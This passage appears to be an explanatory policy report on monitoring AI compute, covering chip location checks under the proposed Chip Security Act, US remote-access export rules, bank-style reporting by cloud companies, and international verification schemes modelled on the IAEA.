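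The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks mandatory. It had not become law by early December 2026, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year to do this, using technology that was "feasible and appropriate" at the time.

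Chip companies have disagreed, at least in public, about whether such technology exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its later announcement makes Foster's account more believable. The draft also allowed easier methods, such as inspections or a company's own statement of where its chips are.

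A more serious objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. A researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and almost nobody bought it. Supporters of the bill reply that a location check doesn't need that kind of access. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's work, such as a kill switch. This is a good answer to the Clipper comparison, but any new function can contain mistakes, so independent experts should test the location check before millions of chips depend on it.

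Nvidia also has a conflict of interest as a monitor, because it earns money from a chip whether or not the buyer smuggles it. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this at the time. In December 2026 Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia is well placed to run the software, but somebody else should check its results.

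### What the law requires in late 2026

American law focuses mainly on Chinese companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to official opinions from 2009 and 2014 that treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export.

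The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes much of the gap. It requires exporters and data centres to get a licence if they know the chips will give "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They must also investigate who owns and controls their customers. Software that recommends products or social media posts is exempt. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports.

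Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 H100s, the first row of the table above. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Linked data centres count as one under this rule, but unrelated ones don't. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, and none of the operators would need a licence or know about the other nine. Using scattered chips for one training run is slower and harder, but the company could run several smaller projects at once. Only an authority that received reports from all ten operators could work out the total.

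*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also loosened one US control, replacing a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case decisions. The conditions require the buyer to run checks to prevent unauthorised remote use, so in these cases the US government relies on Chinese buyers to monitor their own customers.

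The US government cannot learn from these controls that an American company is training a large model in the United States. It could under the Biden order, which has been revoked. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it had not finished that rule when the order was revoked.

The EU requires developers to report their own use of computing power. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before training ends, but this depends on the developer's honesty, and cloud companies have no similar duty to report. Some companies have supported such a duty. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should verify who was using their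 most powerful systems.

### What banks report about their customers

Banks already monitor their customers for governments, roughly as cloud companies might. American banks have to identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, and they pay for all of this themselves. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it detects something suspicious, and it mustn't tell the customer. The law protects it from being sued for reporting.

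FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. It has roughly 300 employees, so each would have to read about 15,000 reports a year for the agency to review them all. Instead, most reports go into a database that police and other agencies can search.

The Bank Policy Institute (2018), a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 they spent about $2.4 billion on fighting money laundering and complying with sanctions. Their systems produced about 16 million alerts, which led to 640,000 reports. At the median bank, only 4% of reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. The spending comes to about $3,750 per report, although it also covered customer checks and other work.

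The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without telling the bank. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, the US Government Accountability Office (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that about 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. It also found that compliance cost the three smallest banks it examined about 2% of their operating expenses, but cost the three largest less than 1%. A similar duty could be a heavier burden for a small cloud company than for Amazon.

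Many of the reports are defensive, meaning the bank files them mainly to protect itself. Suppose a report costs $500 to write, while failing to report a crime brings a $5 million fine. A bank that cared only about money would report any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal. Of the reports near that threshold, about 9,999 in every 10,000 would concern innocent customers. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that raising fines can leave investigators knowing less, because the important reports get lost among the others.

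But banks that face too little pressure may not look for suspicious transactions at all. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. For more than six years, it had not automatically monitored 92% of its American transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The bank could have monitored them, but it had kept its compliance budget down. Only a government could convict it of a crime and fine it.

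Compute reporting could largely avoid overwhelming officials with reports, because very few customers train frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects regulation to focus on five to ten companies, each doing one or two of the largest training runs a year. That would produce at most 20 reports a year, so officials could read every one.

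A fixed threshold would also leave cloud companies with little doubt about when to report, but it would encourage customers to stay just under it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and criminals responded by splitting their deposits. Congress made that splitting a crime, and a compute law could do the same for customers who split a training run between cloud companies to avoid a report. Cloud companies would also need to find out who really owns a business customer. Banks have had to do this since 2018, and in November 2026 FinCEN proposed changing how often they must do it (WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) summarises the proposal).

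### Cloud companies that watch their rivals

Banks rarely compete with the customers they report, but some cloud companies compete with theirs. Google rents computing power to Anthropic while building Gemini to compete with Anthropic's models. Its cloud staff could learn when a rival starts a large training run, and a reporting duty would give them a reason to look more closely at the rival's activity.

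Google already has most of that information because it bills Anthropic. The law could limit the additional checks to identity, quantity and dates, separate the staff who do them from those who build models, and punish any other use of the data. Those limits matter even without a reporting law. Nvidia now makes neoclouds hand over their customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to a report in The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). This may help to catch smugglers, but it also lets Nvidia see which of the neoclouds' customers are growing, and no public authority has said how it may use the lists.

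Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so no outside company can report on it. Under the banking model, developers like this would report on themselves. A public authority would need its own inspectors, who could compare a developer's reports with its electricity use and with the number of chips that manufacturers had delivered.

The government could do all the monitoring itself, by having chips send their signals straight to a public server and putting inspectors in every large data centre. That would remove the companies' conflicts of interest, but the authority would need far more specialists, and foreign customers might avoid American chips that sent data to the US government. FDD Action argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can't keep up with smuggling on the present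 scale without location checks. If that's right, the bureau would also struggle to collect everybody's usage records.

Government access also threatens privacy and trade secrets. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, and a Treasury official went to prison for the leak. A list of every large training run would be valuable to spies and competitors. Developers also have reason to worry about what a government could do with advance notice of their plans, since officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

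The best way to protect customers' information is to collect less of it. A report can include the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates without any code, data or model weights. The authority could delete routine reports after a few years and record every search of the database, and it could be required to get a court order to see more. FinCEN is a useful example of a separate unit that collects reports, but it belongs to a department with many other interests. A unit that monitors compute should be more independent of both trade promotion and the White House.

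Honest customers would still have to do more to comply. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose company supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said the company would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped those customers get approval.

### Could an international body check?

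National monitoring doesn't reassure other countries, since neither the United States nor China will simply believe the other's account of its data centres. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would begin by running evaluations and building up the network of government AI institutes. Later it would agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and try out inspections of data centres.

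Countries would join mainly to get access to chips. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system of AI regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips. Each chip would get a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would check whether a random sample of chips were still where they should be. Belfield thinks AI chips are easier to control than nuclear material. The goods on one nuclear control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

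Belfield also describes a way to look for secret training, proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in 2023. An auditor sends randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge that an idle chip can answer in time and a busy one can't. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Suppose a country has a million chips that it says are idle and secretly trains a model on 20,000 of them. Challenging 150 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one busy chip. If the secret run used only 1,000 chips, the same test would have a 14% chance, and the auditor would need to challenge about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%.

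Most chips aren't idle, so inspectors also have to check that a data centre is doing the work it claims. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested one method for chips that are supposed to be answering users' questions. The inspector reruns a sample of the questions on a trusted computer with the same random numbers and compares the answers. Small rounding differences between computers make an exact match unlikely, so the method checks whether the differences are larger than they should be. Given 300 tokens (words or parts of words) from a heavily compressed version of a model and 300 from the original, it would pick out the compressed version more than 99.9% of the time. The method adds nothing to the data centre's costs, but the inspector has to pay for the reruns and needs a trusted copy of the model.

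These methods check only the chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq, where inspectors visited the sites the government had declared while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. The inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Countries then agreed to give the IAEA more information and wider access, but it still can't inspect a country whose government refuses to let it in. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

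*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests six largely independent verification methods, including functions built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden site that no chip registry would show. But the paper notes that many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested.

The cost needn't be an obstacle. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, far less than the price of one large AI data centre. Political agreement is much harder to get. Belfield's agency would also promote AI research and share its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. That might persuade poorer countries to join, but it would give the agency a reason to want the industry it inspects to grow.

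| | Companies report to a public authority | Government collects the data | International body verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Uses records that companies already have | No reliance on a company's honesty | Countries can check each other |
| Main weakness | Conflicts of interest, and nobody to report a company that does everything itself | Needs many specialists and gives officials a lot of sensitive data | Can't compel a country that refuses |
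| Can it punish? | The authority can | Yes | Only through its members |
| Closest example | Bank reports to FinCEN | Government inspections of exported chips | IAEA |
| Readiness for AI | Could start with existing records | Possible for a few large sites | Needs a treaty and better technology |

Countries can start with company reports and government inspections of the largest sites. If they use compatible chip numbers and reporting forms, an international body could later check the same records.

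### When smaller runs become dangerous

All of this assumes that dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the amount needed, or if developers could easily spread training across many small sites.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations could be matched four years later with about 1.6 × 10^24. The 760 H100s that the American rule allows a Chinese company to rent without a licence could perform that many operations in two months.

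Regulators could lower their compute thresholds as algorithms improve, but they would soon be collecting reports from universities and ordinary businesses. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can apply its strictest rules to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if the model's abilities justify it. Someone has to test the model to judge those abilities, so compute monitoring can't replace evaluation.

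Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips train even more capable models. The first model with a new dangerous ability will therefore probably come from one of the largest developers, and monitoring can help officials learn about it before release. Officials may have only a few months to prepare before open-weight models catch up, judging by UK AISI's comparison of cyber abilities.
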